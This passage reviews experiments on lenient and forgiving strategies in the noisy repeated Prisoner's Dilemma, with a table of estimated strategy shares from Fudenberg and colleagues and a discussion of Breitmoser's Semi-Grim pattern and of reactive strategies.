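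The researchers observed both the intended and the actual move each time, and they used only the last four games of each session, when participants had some experience. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered the strategies' shares well, although it could miss strategies with a share below 5%.

It also considers only the strategies on the list. All 20 were pure, and simulations showed that a GTFT player would look like a TF3T player. When Fudenberg and colleagues added random strategies, most of the leniency still appeared to come from longer memory.

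### How common the lenient strategies were

Eleven of the 20 strategies had a share significantly above zero in at least one of the four main settings. The table gives the estimated shares in per cent, where ε is the computer's error rate. Suspicious TFT opens with D and then plays TFT. 2TF2T defects twice after the other player defects twice in a row.

| Strategy | b/c = 1.5, ε = 1/8 | b/c = 2, ε = 1/8 | b/c = 2.5, ε = 1/8 | b/c = 4, ε = 1/8 | b/c = 4, ε = 1/16 | b/c = 4, ε = 0 |
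|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| TFT | 19 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| TF2T | 5 | 0 | 17 | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| TF3T | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 42 | 0 |
| 2TFT | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 2TF2T | 0 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Grim Trigger | 14 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Lenient Grim 2 | 6 | 18 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Lenient Grim 3 | 6 | 28 | 24 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| ALLD | 29 | 17 | 14 | 23 | 5 | 7 |
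| Suspicious TFT | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

Excluding ALLC, lenient strategies had a share of 18% at b/c = 1.5 and close to 60% at each higher ratio with the same error rate. People also forgave more readily as cooperation became more valuable. At b/c = 2, most lenient players used a version of Grim Trigger that tolerated one or two rounds with a defection before defecting permanently. At b/c = 4, the three forgiving strategies TF2T, TF3T and 2TF2T had a combined share of 41%.

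The strategies theorists have studied most were less popular. When the computer made errors and b/c was 2 or more, TFT's share never exceeded 9%. Win-Stay Lose-Shift did not appear, even at b/c = 4, where it is an equilibrium of the noisy game.

TF2T is not an equilibrium at any of these ratios, because alternating between D and C earns more against it. But the estimated share of players who alternated was not significant, so TF2T rarely met the kind of opponent that had lowered its score in Axelrod's second tournament. At b/c = 2 and above, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful strategies were lenient.

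One lenient strategy, Lenient Grim 2, does better in theory. It is an equilibrium with errors and b/c = 4, but not without errors. Without errors, a player can defect against it once, in round one, without losing anything later. Errors make that defection risky, because one more bad round would end cooperation for good.

### What changed without mistakes

When the computer made no errors, the estimated shares of TF2T, TF3T and 2TF2T all fell to zero. Participants cooperated after 42% of their partner's first defections, compared with 66% at an error rate of 1/8 and 77% at 1/16. They were also less willing to cooperate again after a punishment.

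Leniency was highest at the lower error rate, where TF3T alone had a share of 42%, so it did not increase steadily with noise. Fudenberg and colleagues found this surprising and left it for future work.

They also re-estimated the strategies players used in two earlier experiments that had no errors. In those experiments and their own error-free sessions, 76% of players used ALLC, TFT, Suspicious TFT or ALLD, all of which need at most one round of memory. In the noisy games, 33% of players used one of these four strategies.

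A separate test, which did not depend on a list of strategies, checked whether the partner's move two rounds earlier helped to predict a participant's choice. It controlled for both players' moves in the previous round, the participant's own move two rounds earlier and how cooperative the participant generally was. The partner's earlier move clearly helped to predict choices in the noisy games, but not significantly in the error-free sessions.

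Other researchers have asked participants for their strategies directly. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had participants specify plans for games without noise, and most chose ALLD, TFT or Grim Trigger. In *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2018), Julian Romero and Yaroslav Rosokha let participants build their own rules for much longer games, with a continuation probability of 0.99. These rules mostly resembled the same three strategies, but some used moves from before the last round. People can evidently use a longer memory, but they seem to rely on it mainly when a single defection might be an accident.

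### Whether people ignore their own moves

A reactive-1 player is equally likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation and after defecting against a cooperator, because the co-player's last move was C in both cases. People don't seem to behave this way. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski found in 1996 that participants rarely cooperated after defecting against a cooperator, whereas a TFT player always would. Wedekind and Milinski took this as evidence for Win-Stay Lose-Shift. Fudenberg and colleagues disagree, because the same participants also rarely cooperated after mutual defection, which fits a grim strategy better.

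Yves Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, found a similar pattern in four experiments. People tended to cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and randomise when only one player had cooperated. Breitmoser calls this "Semi-Grim", and its memory-1 list is roughly (1, q, q, 0), in the order CC, CD, DC, DD with the player's own move first. Semi-Grim is not a reactive strategy, because that would require the first and third entries to be equal (q = 1) and the second and fourth to be equal (q = 0). At q = 1/2, the list is halfway between TFT, (1, 0, 1, 0), and a player who repeats their own last move, (1, 1, 0, 0).

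Averages over many people can be misleading here. Suppose a population contains only TFT and ALLD players, and nobody makes mistakes. Only ALLD players ever defect against a cooperator, and they do so in round one against TFT. The pooled data would then show 100% cooperation after mutual cooperation and 0% after defecting against a cooperator. People would appear to respond to their own moves, although they all use reactive strategies. Breitmoser's evidence is harder to dismiss because he found the Semi-Grim pattern in individuals as well as in the aggregate.

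The estimates by Fudenberg and colleagues differ. Of the eleven strategies in the table, only the three versions of Grim Trigger depend on the player's own moves. With an error rate of 1/8, their combined share was 26%, 53%, 37% and 20% as b/c rose from 1.5 to 4, and the eight reactive strategies made up the rest.

These shares could be too low or too high. Some people counted as Grim players may have been punishing for three or more rounds, which is hard to tell from permanent punishment in a game of about eight rounds. If only their partner's defections set off the punishment, they were playing a reactive strategy with a longer memory. On the other hand, the list did not include Semi-Grim, so anyone who used it was counted as playing another strategy.

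A Semi-Grim player can look like a reactive player with two rounds of memory. After a long run of mutual cooperation, this player answers a first defection with cooperation with probability q. After a second consecutive defection, the player cooperates with probability q only if they cooperated after the first, so the overall probability is q². With q = 1/2, an observer who ignored the player's own moves would see 50% cooperation after one defection and 25% after two, and might mistake this for a noisy form of TF2T.

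The difference affects what happens after a mistake. If two Semi-Grim players with q = 1/2 have been cooperating and one defects by accident, they are equally likely to return to mutual cooperation or to end up in lasting mutual defection. Two TFT players would take turns defecting, and two TF2T players would keep cooperating. The best-reply results also change, because a Semi-Grim player's next move depends partly on its own past moves, so its co-player can't safely ignore them.

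One defence of reactive models is that they isolate the part of conditional cooperation that gives the other player a reason to cooperate. The regression by Fudenberg and colleagues supports this for noisy games, since the partner's move two rounds earlier still affected participants' choices after controlling for their own moves.
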